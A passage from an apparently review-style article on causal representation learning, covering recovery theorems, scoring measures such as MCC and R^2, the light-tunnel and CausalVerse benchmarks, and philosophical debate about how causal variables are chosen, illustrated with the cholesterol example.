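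| Pairs, independent variables | Both images | The values of unchanged variables | Variables up to order and units | Nature, or whoever changes the scene |
| Pairs, causal variables | Both images | The noise terms of variables that nobody intervened on | Variables up to order and units; graph | Whoever intervenes, knowingly or not |
| Video with actions | Frames in order and actions | The usual development of untouched variables | Groups, or single variables if the actions are varied enough | The agent |
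| Sparse influence | Frames in order, or actions | The pattern of arrows | Variables, some possibly blended; graph | The agent or nature, with sparsity assumed by people |
| Several views | Simultaneous recordings | The values of shared variables | Shared variables, as groups | People who install the sensors |

The property must also fail for any combination that includes a variable from outside the group. The linked model doesn't meet this condition when an experiment cuts $Z_2$ off from its cause. The distribution of $Z_1$ stays the same, but so does the distribution of the reading $X_2$, which blends both variables. A learner therefore can't identify $Z_1$ just by looking for a quantity whose distribution doesn't change.

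The same caution applies to a new result that Yao and colleagues derive from their framework. They claim that a learner that knows the causal order of the targets can recover every variable, up to order and units, from one soft intervention on each, for any mechanisms and any smooth invertible mixing function. But in the linked model a learner can replace $Z_2$ with $Z_2 - 0.25Z_1$, and the score the proof relies on still doesn't change when somebody intervenes on $Z_1$. So the condition fails here too, and the blending found in earlier work on soft interventions remains.

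*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves a more modest theorem that allows for this blending. For linear systems that meet three assumptions, and with at least as many environments as latent variables, it recovers the graph, along with variables that may be blended with those that surround them.

The framework also shows that a learner generally can't recover a variable if no known invariance applies to it. One exception is a variable that is independent of those already recovered, as with the cup and the kettle. A model may therefore predict new settings of variables that changed during training, or new combinations of them, but its predictions about a variable that no signal isolates aren't guaranteed to be correct.

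### What is causal about it?

To test whether recovery depends on causes, Yao and colleagues simulated a change that makes no causal sense, which they call a "nintervention". In a chain $Z_1 \to Z_2 \to Z_3$, they gave $Z_2$ new values unrelated to $Z_1$ but let $Z_3$ keep responding to the old values of $Z_2$. A real change to $Z_2$ would normally affect $Z_3$. The distributions of $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ stayed the same, so their theory predicts that a learner should recover these two as a group. The learned group explained 86% of the variation in $Z_1$ and 87% in $Z_3$, but only 7% in $Z_2$.

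This was a small simulation with three variables, but it supports the claim that an unchanged distribution is enough to find variables, whatever kept it unchanged. Yao and colleagues accept that recovering the graph needs causal assumptions, such as real interventions or a particular form for the mechanisms. For example, a learner that mistook the change in this simulation for a real intervention on $Z_2$ would see that $Z_3$ had not responded and wrongly conclude that $Z_2$ has no effect on it.

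They also tried the principle on a real causal question, whether exposure to a chemical changes how often ants groom one another. People had labelled the grooming in only some of the videos, and a network had to label the rest. Yao and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the network to make equally large errors in every video:

$$\text{total error} + \lambda \times \text{variance of the error between videos}$$

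When people had labelled some of the videos, ordinary training gave an estimate whose bias was as large as the true effect. Setting $\lambda = 100$ reduced the bias to 20% of the effect on average, but much larger values made performance worse again. The study measured the bias of the estimate and did not check whether the network had recovered any latent variables. Yao and colleagues note that in other tests, methods of this kind have not consistently predicted better than ordinary training under changed conditions.

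They ask what is causal in causal representation learning, and answer that the causal content comes from people's assumptions about what stays invariant. If somebody has reason to believe that a certain property of the kettle's temperature stays the same when the robot moves the cup, the variable that the learner finds gets its meaning from that belief. In their view, a learned model counts as true if it predicts the effects that people observe when they act.

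*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets a similar but more specific test. The ambiguity that remains after learning must be small enough that the learned variables, or groups of them, can be interpreted causally and are compatible with interventions.

By this test, a group can be enough for some purposes. If the learner has recovered the kettle's temperature and water level only as a blend, a robot could still use a model in which "the state of the kettle" affects the steam in the room. Yao and colleagues cite results showing that such coarser models can give the same causal effects under mild conditions. But the robot could not use this model to predict the effect of adding water at a fixed temperature, because the model has no separate variables for water level and temperature.

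## Do the methods recover known causes in practice?

To check whether a method has found the true variables, researchers have to know what those variables are. Nobody has a list of them for a real kitchen, a cell or the climate, so most papers test their methods on simulated data, usually data that meet the assumptions of their own theorem. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) tests its exact and approximate recovery results on separate simulated datasets.

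Tests on simulated data that meets an algorithm's assumptions show that it works when its theorem applies. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend simulated data as necessary for evaluating causal methods, but object that researchers rarely test a method outside its own assumptions, so practitioners have little idea how it will behave in imperfect conditions. They also point out that identifiability does not show how well an algorithm can estimate the answer in practice.

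Two benchmarks from 2025 offer harder tests, one using a physical device with known inputs and the other using computer-rendered scenes. Their results are easy to misread without some knowledge of how the scores work.

### How researchers score recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether each learned variable matches one true variable. Researchers compute the correlation between every true variable and every learned one, ignore the sign, pair the variables off so that the total is as high as possible, and take the average:

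$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here $\pi$ pairs each of the $d$ true variables with a learned one. A score of 1 means the variables were recovered up to order and scale. If the units may change nonlinearly, researchers can use rank correlation, which depends only on the ranking of the values.

The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, measures whether the learned variables together contain the right information. Researchers fit a regression that predicts a true variable from the learned ones, and report the share of its variation that the regression explains:

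$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z - \text{prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

Suppose that a kettle's temperature $T$ and a cup's position $C$ are independent, each with variance 1 in suitable units, and that the learned variables are $(T+C)/\sqrt2$ and $(T-C)/\sqrt2$. The sum and difference of the learned variables, divided by $\sqrt2$, are exactly $T$ and $C$, so $R^2$ is 1. But each learned variable has a correlation of only 0.71 with each true one, so the MCC is 0.71, and neither learned variable represents the kettle's temperature alone. With equal blends of more variables, the MCC falls further, to 0.5 for four variables and 0.25 for sixteen, while $R^2$ remains 1.

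MCC can also be too high when the true variables affect one another. In the linked model, where $Z_1 := U_1$ and $Z_2 := Z_1 + U_2$, a learner might return the noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$. Its first variable is correct, and its second has a correlation of 0.71 with $Z_2$. The MCC is therefore 0.85, although the learned model has no causal arrow. If the link were weaker, with $Z_2 := 0.3Z_1 + U_2$, the same mistake would score 0.98.

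Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied such errors systematically. They built representations directly from known variables instead of training networks, so any misleading score came from the measure itself. When the true variables were highly correlated, blended representations reached an MCC of up to 0.97. Random representations also scored above zero, by an amount that grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ learned variables and $n$ samples. With 100 random numbers for each of 100 images, that is about 0.3. $R^2$ was robust to both problems, but it doesn't distinguish representations that blend the true variables from those that match them.

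The two scores remain standard, but researchers don't always compute them the same way. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) reports both, along with a comparison of the learned and true causal graphs. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the name MCC for a score that takes the best $R^2$ any single learned variable achieves for each true variable, without matching the variables one-to-one. The blended kettle and cup score 0.5 on this version instead of 0.71.

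Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose counting mistakes instead. For each learned variable and each true variable, they test whether the two are related when the other true variables are held fixed. The score is the number of test results that differ from what the method's theorem guarantees. In the linked model, the learned variable $U_2$ equals $Z_2 - Z_1$, so it still depends on $Z_1$ when $Z_2$ is fixed, and with reliable tests the score would be 1. This score shows an error that is easy to miss with an MCC of 0.85, but like MCC, it can be computed only when the true variables are known.

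### A light tunnel with known inputs

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on an optical experiment called the light tunnel. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarizing filters onto a camera. Sensors record the light intensity at three positions, the lamp's current and, with some noise, the filter angles. A computer sets the brightness of each colour ($R$, $G$, $B$) and the angles of the two filters ($\theta_1$, $\theta_2$). These five inputs serve as the latent variables, and the learner receives only images and sensor readings.

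The mixing function is simple by the standards of the field. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0$$

where $\beta_0$ accounts for the light that gets through even when the filters are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames form a ring around the image that shows the position of each filter. To confirm that the images contain enough information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network with the right answers. It predicted the inputs of new images with an $R^2$ of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.91 on another.

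The computer also generates any causal links among the inputs. The experiment can therefore test assumptions about the mixing function, but not whether structural causal models describe natural systems well. Gamella and colleagues add that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but success wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere.

The study tested one method from each of three families. The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues learns from separate interventions. A multiview method compares sensors that share some latent variables. CITRIS learns from a sequence of images and a record of which variable each intervention changed. The study then repeated every test with a noise-free simulator in place of the tunnel. The simulator used physical formulas for the sensor readings and a small network for the images.

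| Method and score | Ideal | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: wrong entries in the graph, out of 20 | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average $R^2$ of each input with its own learned group | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest $R^2$ of an input with another input's group | near 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

For the contrastive test, the inputs followed a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the theorem requires. The method received 10,000 images with no intervention and another 10,000 for each input intervened on. It worked fairly well on the simulator. On the real images, five training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave very different graphs.

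Gamella and colleagues attribute this drop to noise. The lamp regulates its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, which interferes with the sensors, and the sensors also add noise. The theorem can be extended to noise that is simply added to each observation, but the strength of the tunnel's noise relative to the light depends on the filter angles. The method depends on detecting where an intervention acted, and they suggest that noise may make this hard.

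The multiview test used four views: the camera images, a group of sensors that respond only to the lamp, and one sensor for each angle. The method should recover what each pair of views shares. It recovered the three colours that the images and the lamp sensors share, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue in one of the tuning runs. It failed to recover the angle that the images share with each angle sensor, with an $R^2$ of about 0.38 for each angle in the same run.

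The method recovered the lamp settings better than the angles, which is the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Different lamp settings can give similar readings on the lamp sensors, which violates the assumption that the mixing function is invertible, while the angle sensors satisfy it almost perfectly. The network that processed the images did not learn the angles. It was large enough to do so, since the same network predicted them with an $R^2$ of 0.99 when trained on the correct values. Using the simulator did not markedly improve the results.

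The run also shows how a high $R^2$ can arise without recovery. The representation shared by the images and the lamp sensors predicted $\theta_2$ with an $R^2$ of 0.64, although the lamp sensors carry no direct information about the filters. Because the inputs were causally linked, a representation of the colours alone can predict an angle to some extent. Gamella and colleagues corrected a statement about this score and clarified that the tunnel's inputs are recoverable from its images, after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who has worked on several of the theorems above, and his colleagues.

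In the CITRIS test, red and the first filter's angle, $\theta_1$, drifted at random, green moved towards red, and blue moved towards green. The second filter turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. CITRIS trained on a sequence of 80,000 observations but didn't separate the inputs, either on real data or on data from a noise-free simulator. Because it also failed on the simulated data, Gamella and colleagues could not attribute the failure to the real mixing function alone. They suspect that one of the method's many interacting parts failed, but did not establish which.

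The methods were also difficult to run. Many had no public or well-documented code, which limited the choice. In early trials, the contrastive method failed whenever the noise in the causal model had a non-zero average, and it needed a deeper image network than the original. The original developers helped with two of the methods, and Gamella and colleagues first tested their set-up on simulated data like that in the original papers. Across 54 settings of the contrastive method, the average recovery score on the tunnel data stayed between 0.18 and 0.36. Longer training and several changes to CITRIS also made no difference, but the team couldn't rule out that other network designs or more data would have helped the multiview method and CITRIS.

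Researchers have since used the tunnel for other purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same benchmark data to predict how the red setting affects a light sensor while both angles are hidden, and *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trains classifiers in two environments and tests them in another. Both tasks test prediction under changed conditions, and a model can predict well without recovering the five inputs.

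### Rendered scenes with adjustable assumptions

A physical device allows only a few latent variables. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead render realistic images and videos from causal models they specify. Their benchmark has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos across 24 scenes in four areas: people in rooms, physical processes, robots handling objects, and traffic. Most scenes have between 3 and about 100 causal variables, such as the mass of a ball or the speed of a car.

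Researchers can change the simulation to satisfy or violate a theorem's assumptions. The main image test left the simulation as it was, so many assumptions did not hold. It used three scenes, each of which condenses a physical process into a single image: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes between materials. Chen and colleagues compared four CRL methods with a network trained on the true variables, and the averages over the three scenes were:

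| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that the images contain the variables and that the network can extract them. Three of the CRL methods also have a high $R^2$, so they kept most of the information, but their low MCCs mean they blended the variables, as in the example of the kettle and the cup.

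A low MCC counts against some methods more than others. The multiview and contrastive methods are designed to recover groups of variables, so their theory allows blending within a group. The sufficient-change method, which relies on differences between environments, aims to separate individual variables, but it needs at least $2n+1$ environments if $n$ variables change between them. The test had four views, which is enough for only one such variable. Mechanism sparsity needs a sparse causal graph, and Chen and colleagues did not make theirs sparse.

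To test the effect of meeting an assumption, they generated a new version of the spring scene with 40,040 images and enough views for the sufficient-change method. The method's MCC improved clearly, which is some evidence that the theorem's condition matters in practice, though only from one method on one scene. They also broke the condition further in the images of people in rooms. Limiting the data to a single room lowered the score slightly, and attaching the wrong room labels did more damage, reducing the method's $R^2$ to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

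Causes were harder to recover from video. Chen and colleagues tried five methods on a scene of falling objects and a scene with a robot, and no MCC exceeded 0.26. iVAE, which had done well on simulated variables in its original paper, scored 0.19 on both. A method that favours sparse influences did best, by a small margin.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, a 2026 study by an overlapping group, improved some of these scores by changing the training task while keeping the causal constraints the same. On the ball scene, which has seven latent variables, the MCC rose from 0.48 with a task that reconstructs the input images to 0.62 with a contrastive task, which trains the network to match two altered versions of the same image. On the robot videos, which have 57 changing variables, the same kind of switch raised the MCC from 0.25 to 0.36, while reconstructing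 hidden parts of the input lowered it to 0.08.

The choice of task made a large difference to the results, which the identifiability theorems don't predict. The theorems describe the best possible solution given unlimited data, and under their assumptions any task that preserves all the information could work. The study offers no theory of which task suits which constraint.

### Cells and climate

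Scientists are most interested in systems whose variables nobody knows. Genetic experiments are a natural case, since biologists can perturb chosen genes and record the activity of thousands of others in single cells. Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a recovery theorem for soft interventions and used their method to predict the effects of combined gene perturbations. Lopez and colleagues (2023) modelled single cells using the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

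Accurate predictions about new combinations are weak evidence that a method has found the true variables, though they are useful to biologists, who cannot test every pair of genes. In the linked model, if two experiments change different mechanisms, a learner could predict their combined result without finding any latent variable. It would only need to add the changes that each experiment made to the inverse covariance matrix of the readings. A more informative test would use pairs that act on the same mechanism, where simple addition should fail.

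Climate science raises a similar problem. Yao and colleagues mention a 2024 study that used CRL to understand climate physics from raw measurements. Climate emulation, in which a fast learned model imitates a slow physical simulation, has one advantage over work with measurements alone, because researchers can rerun the simulation with, for example, more carbon dioxide and check the emulator's prediction. But the simulation calculates temperature, pressure and wind at points on a grid, and doesn't list the large-scale patterns that an emulator should use as its variables. Two emulators that blend those patterns differently could produce the same maps.

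Chen and colleagues make the same objection to evaluating CRL by its performance on practical tasks generally. A method that improves image classification, for instance, may have found real causal factors or correlations that happen to help with that task.

How much recovery an application needs depends on the question. Suppose researchers want to know how a drug affects cell growth, and the cells' hidden state influences both which cells receive the drug and how fast they grow. Yao and colleagues show that the learned variables describing this state can remain blended, because the analysis only has to adjust for all of them together. But if growth itself is a learned variable, known only up to a change of units, researchers can't calculate the drug's average effect on it. They would need to measure growth directly or ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on units, such as how much information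 the drug provides about growth.

### From unlimited data to a finite sample

The theorems assume access to the exact distribution of the data. In the linked model, the learner finds $Z_2$ by looking for a combination of readings that is uncorrelated with $Z_1$ in environment 2, where the experimenter has removed the link between them. In a finite sample, two unrelated variables have a small correlation by chance, typically about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ observations. The learner therefore returns something like $Z_2 - 0.1Z_1$ with 100 observations and $Z_2 - 0.01Z_1$ with 10,000.

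The strength of the experiment matters too. For the theorem, any change in the variance of $Z_1$ is enough to identify it. But the logarithm of a variance estimated from $n$ normal observations has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt n$. If we require the true difference to be twice the standard error, then

$$\log\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} \ge \frac{4}{\sqrt n}$$

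An experiment that quadruples the variance needs about ten observations in each environment, but one that raises it by 10% needs about 1,800. Both figures assume the learner already knows which combination of readings to examine. A real learner has to search for it among many combinations, some of which will appear to change by chance, so it needs more data. It may also have to learn a nonlinear mixing function from the same images.

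Some differences are therefore easy to detect in theory but very hard to detect in practice. Gamella and colleagues suggest, for example, that the contrastive method may have failed because it lacked the statistical power to detect interventions through a noisy camera. It had 10,000 images per environment, far more than many laboratories could collect for each drug or gene.

Training can introduce a separate error, because the theorems describe the model that fits best and training may stop at a worse one. If researchers know the true variables, they can check for this by training the same network with those variables as labels, as both benchmarks did. The supervised networks succeeded, so the networks could represent the right solution, but this doesn't show that training without labels could have found it with the same amount of data.

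### Choosing a model without the answers

Anyone who applies CRL to a new system will have to choose among several trained models. In the 2019 disentanglement experiment, the random seed could matter more than the method, and a good fit to the images didn't identify the good runs. Other causal methods have similar problems. Poinsot and colleagues reran RealCause, a tool that generates realistic test data with known causal effects, on data where the true average effect was 4.02. The original RealCause paper reports an error of 0.17, but across 20 random seeds on the same data, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77.

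Published tests often use information about the true system that wouldn't be available for a new one. CITRIS originally chose among its models with a measure that requires the true variables. Gamella and colleagues dropped that measure as unrealistic, but their own tests still gave some methods this kind of help. They cut the contrastive method's graph down to the same number of arrows as the true graph, as that method's original paper did, and told the multiview method which of its learned variables each pair of views should share. The 2026 comparison of training tasks also ranks the tasks by their MCC, which nobody can calculate when the true variables are unknown.

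One common substitute is to train the model several times from different random starting points and calculate the MCC between the runs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes this as the way to use the score when the true variables are unknown. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, and it would have revealed the contrastive method's failure on the light tunnel, where the graphs varied widely. Agreement is less informative because every run can make the same mistake. If the noise in the linked model is uniform, independent component analysis will return $U_1$ and $U_2$ every time, given enough data, so the runs will agree almost perfectly even though they all miss the arrow.

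A better check would be to withhold some experiments during training and compare the model's predictions with their results. The withheld experiments should be of a new kind, because a learner can often predict combinations of familiar ones without a causal model. For example, if all the training experiments changed how much a variable fluctuates, researchers could withhold one that fixes its value. Fixing $Z_2$ in the linked model would be such a test, because the noise-term solution predicts the wrong effect on the readings.

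## Who decides what counts as a causal variable?

The benchmarks compare learned variables with a list of true ones that a person wrote. The recovery theorems also assume a true set of variables and show that a learner can find it. Before CRL existed as a field, philosophers of causation were asking whether there is one correct list.

### Ambiguous manipulations

Their standard example is cholesterol. Researchers once thought high cholesterol caused heart attacks. They later learned that there are two kinds: low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which causes heart attacks, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which helps prevent them. The original test measured the sum of the two.

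In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines invent a population in which 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. They consider one version in which HDL protects the heart and another in which only total cholesterol matters.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease if HDL protects | Risk if only the total matters |
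|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% | 80% |

If HDL protects, 61% of the people with medium total cholesterol develop heart disease. But if a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the patient's risk becomes either 10% or 80%, depending on how the treatment works. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They consider several ways to describe its effect, including giving the whole range, averaging over beliefs about how the treatment works, and answering "can't tell". A single number would be misleading, but a randomized trial produces one. A trial whose diet raised HDL in half of its patients and LDL in the other half would report a risk of 45%. If nine patients in ten reached medium by way of LDL, the trial would report 73%.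 Neither result would show that it depends on the diet. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that the ambiguity remains even if the trial has no confounding and no random error.

Ambiguous variables also cause errors in algorithms that search for causes. Suppose that HDL causes one further disease, LDL causes another, and researchers record only the two diseases, total cholesterol and heart disease. There are 12 questions of the form "does changing this variable affect that one?". With unlimited data, an algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations returns "no effect" for six of them and "unknown" for the rest. Two of the six "no effect" results are wrong, because changing total cholesterol does affect both further diseases. For example, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a patient a 90% risk of the HDL disease if HDL is high and 20%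 if it is low. If the algorithm allows for ambiguity, only two of the six definite results remain. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show similar mistakes in standard search methods, and propose using independent components of the data to detect badly defined variables.

If only the total matters, a patient with medium cholesterol has a 30% risk of heart disease whichever of the two ways they reached that level, so total cholesterol is a usable cause of heart disease. It is still ambiguous as a cause of the two further diseases. It is usable for heart disease only because the two risks are exactly equal. The faithfulness assumption, on which several of the recovery theorems rely, excludes such coincidences, so Spirtes and Scheines have to weaken it before their method can accept total cholesterol as a cause.

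One reply is that the ambiguity comes from the measurement. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* discusses the same problem with body mass index, and grants that the index is a coarse proxy for obesity, which is better described by many separate factors. But those factors have a definite effect on health whether or not anyone can measure them. On this view, a correct fine-grained description exists, and ambiguity shows only that researchers have not found it yet.

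### The argument against a single true set

Blends that lose no information are harder to dismiss. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, takes two particles on a line, with independent positions $P_1$ and $P_2$, and describes them by two other quantities:

$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2$$

These are the same blends that served as instrument readings in the unlinked model, but Spirtes asks why they shouldn't be the variables themselves. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then $C = 7$ and $D = 8$. Moving the first particle to 0 changes $C$ to 3 and $D$ to 6, so an action on one position changes both new variables. Conversely, changing $C$ to 4 while $D$ stays at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4.

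*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not explain why we expect the next one to be green.

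Applied to CRL, the argument runs as follows.

1. A recovery theorem promises a match with the true variables, apart from their order and units. It needs a true set that differs from blends of its members.
2. An invertible blend describes the same system completely. Any statement about LDL and HDL has a translation into statements about their total and their difference.
3. Observations therefore cannot favour one description without further assumptions, and the theorems add the assumption that each experiment acts on one variable.
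4. Whether an action changes one variable or two depends on the description.
5. So the data single out a true set only after somebody has decided which actions count as acting on one variable.

In the cholesterol example, a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50, for a total of 180 and a difference of 80. One laboratory has a drug that lowers LDL by 30, which reduces the total to 150 and the difference to 50. Another has a drug that lowers both LDL and HDL by 15, which reduces the total to 150 but leaves the difference at 80. Spirtes thinks a drug like the second would not be surprising.

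Suppose the first laboratory also has a drug that acts only on HDL, and the second has one that acts only on the difference. If the levels are normally distributed and the drugs work as perfect interventions, both laboratories can meet the conditions of the linear theorem by Squires and colleagues. The first will recover LDL and HDL, and the second will recover the total and the difference. Each result correctly predicts the effects of that laboratory's own drugs. If the laboratories pooled their data, there would normally be no pair of variables for which each of the four drugs acts on only one, so the theorem would no longer apply.

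Much of the debate is about whether anything besides a person's choice favours one description over another. Spirtes's blends $C$ and $D$ have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and no hidden common cause links them. Causal models usually require unconnected variables to be independent, which counts in favour of the positions. But independence doesn't always settle the matter. If LDL and HDL are independent and normal with equal variances, their total and difference are independent too, as in the rotated model. Simplicity may also favour one description. In another of Spirtes's examples, $A$ affects $B$, but when the pair is translated into blends, each blend affects the other.

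Location looks like a better guide. The two particles are in different places, so changing $C$ without changing $D$ would take simultaneous, coordinated actions at both. Spirtes accepts that this may settle the case of the particles, but gives two reasons why it doesn't settle most others. First, a manipulation has the same predicted effects whether it is deliberate or accidental, and people who pass a law or administer a drug seldom know which variables they are changing. Second, many variables of interest don't occupy separate places. Inflation and gross domestic product, for example, are properties of the same economy.

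Established theory can sometimes substitute for experiments. Dong gives the example of doubling the distance between the earth and the moon. There may be no physically possible way to change only that distance, but Newtonian mechanics still determines how the tides would change. Dong doubts that the medical and social sciences often have such theories.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, Franklin-Hall (2016) criticises the philosopher James Woodward's influential account, which explains causes in terms of interventions. She argues that without effective limits on the choice of variables, the account either gives no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to a low-level one, or favours explanations that are too abstract. Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables, but later dropped this condition for his most general notion of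 cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) questions the change, because the theory is meant to be useful for reasoning about manipulation.

The argument undermines the idea that a system can learn causal variables from the world without anyone first specifying which changes to the world matter. It does not make causal claims arbitrary, because once a laboratory has chosen which drugs and outcomes to study, it can still be wrong about what the drugs do.

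### Checking a coarse description against a fine one

Work on causal abstraction starts from two models, one fine and one coarse, and asks whether they agree. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019) gave formal definitions. The basic idea is that two procedures should give the same result: intervening on the fine system and then summarizing it, or summarizing first and then intervening on the coarse model. Let $\tau$ be the map from fine states to coarse ones, and let $\omega$ translate each fine intervention $i$ into a coarse one. The coarse distribution $Q$ agrees with the fine distribution $P$ if

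$$\tau\big(P^{\,do(i)}\big) = Q^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

for every intervention $i$ in some stated collection.

In the cholesterol example, $\tau$ replaces HDL and LDL with their total and leaves heart disease unchanged. The fine interventions "high HDL, low LDL" and "low HDL, high LDL" both become "set the total to medium". If HDL protects against heart disease, the fine model gives a risk of 10% for the first and 80% for the second. A coarse model can give only one number for both, so no coarse model can satisfy the condition. The best compromise is 45%, which is off by 35 percentage points in each case.

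Whether total cholesterol counts as a causal variable depends on which interventions are available. If the available diets all keep HDL low and vary only LDL, a low total always gives a risk of 40% and a medium total always gives 80%, so total cholesterol is a good variable for choosing among them. It stops being one when somebody introduces a diet that raises HDL. The answer also depends on what the coarse model includes. If only the total matters for heart disease, the coarse model agrees with the fine one under all four combinations of HDL and LDL, but it no longer does if we add the disease that HDL causes.

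Schölkopf and colleagues also warn that equations can correctly describe how a system changes over time and still lose their causal meaning if simplifying the system did not preserve its causal structure. Accurate forecasts from a coarse model therefore do not show that it satisfies the condition.

Causal abstraction can test a proposed variable, but it doesn't propose one. The test requires a fine-grained model, or at least fine-grained interventions. A robot designer who already had a correct model of every object in a kitchen would have less need for causal representation learning.

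### Building variables from their effects

Causal feature learning, developed by Chalupka and colleagues, works in the other direction. It starts with fine states and an outcome, and puts two states in the same group if setting the system to either has the same effect on the outcome:

$$x \sim x' \quad\text{if}\quad P(Y \mid do(x)) = P(Y \mid do(x'))$$

The groups become the values of a new variable.

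If HDL protects against heart disease, the four combinations in the table carry four different risks, so the procedure merges none of them and total cholesterol does not appear as a variable. If only the total matters, the two medium combinations both carry a risk of 30%, so the procedure merges them and constructs a variable with three values: low, medium and high total cholesterol.

If the outcome is the HDL disease, the same procedure merges states that differ only in LDL, so the new variable is HDL. If the outcome is heart disease and the HDL disease jointly, all four states are distinct again. The method therefore identifies which differences matter to a given outcome instead of which variables are the true ones, and a person chooses the outcome.

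In real data, two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so somebody also has to decide how small a difference to ignore when grouping. Telling a risk of 30% from one of 35% takes about 1,400 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. With images, the method also has to generalize from a small sample of altered pictures, because even a picture of ten by ten black or white pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible states, too many to test. But the method does not depend on a hidden set of variables that produced the pictures, or on the number of such variables, which most recovery theorems assume is known.

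### Variables for a purpose

Schölkopf and colleagues already accept that the right level of detail depends on the world, but also on the tasks of interest and the available data, including which interventions are possible and what people know about the domain. They do not say how to get from a task to a set of variables. Several later researchers have tried to make this step more precise.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, proposes judging a world model's internal state by whether it holds enough information for its intended use. Suppose a robot must avoid scalding anyone, but its camera cannot show how hot the kettle is. A state that predicts every future image may omit the temperature, which would make it useless for this task. Conversely, a state that is sufficient for choosing actions can leave out the pattern on the tiles. These points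 largely restate known results, but they count against the idea that a better representation is simply one that keeps more information.

Kori and Russo apply the same idea to identifiability, and list the harmless differences separately for each part of a world model. In their example, two models of the table with the blocks differ only in which slot holds the red block and which holds the blue one, and can still lead to identical predictions and decisions.

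A difference is harmless only if the rest of the model changes with it. Suppose the learned model stores the red block in the second slot and doubles every position. The action "push the red block" must then affect the second slot, with twice the predicted effect. A goal 0.4 metres along the table must also become 0.8 in the learned units, because a robot still using 0.4 would stop the block at 0.2 metres. If one change of description works for the state, actions, transitions and goal together, the best plans in the two models correspond. If any of them fails to match, separate guarantees for the parts do not guarantee the robot's behaviour.

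In Kori and Russo's account, the right target is the weakest equivalence that preserves the prediction, intervention or decision somebody has in mind. Forecasting may not require distinguishing between Markov-equivalent causal graphs, but a robot may need to, because the graphs can imply different effects for the same action. Kori and Russo offer a framework without a worked system, so it is still unknown how weak the equivalence can be in a realistic task.

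Yao, Huang and colleagues, whose 2025 score counts unwanted dependences, treat learned variables as proxy measurements of causal variables. A blood test for total cholesterol is such a measurement, but its result depends on two causal variables, LDL and HDL cholesterol. It is therefore a poor instrument for predicting a drug's effect on LDL, however reliable its readings are. On this view, the requirements for a representation depend on the analysis that uses it. But the view still defines measurements in terms of underlying causal variables, so it does not settle which variables an analysis should be about.

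Dong reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary causal studies, proposing that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is definite and the intervention is a reasonable way to find it. Total cholesterol can therefore be unsuitable for a study of heart disease but suitable for a study of another condition. Dong suggests asking whether to use something as a cause in a certain type of study, rather than whether it is a cause.

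### Starting from concepts people already have

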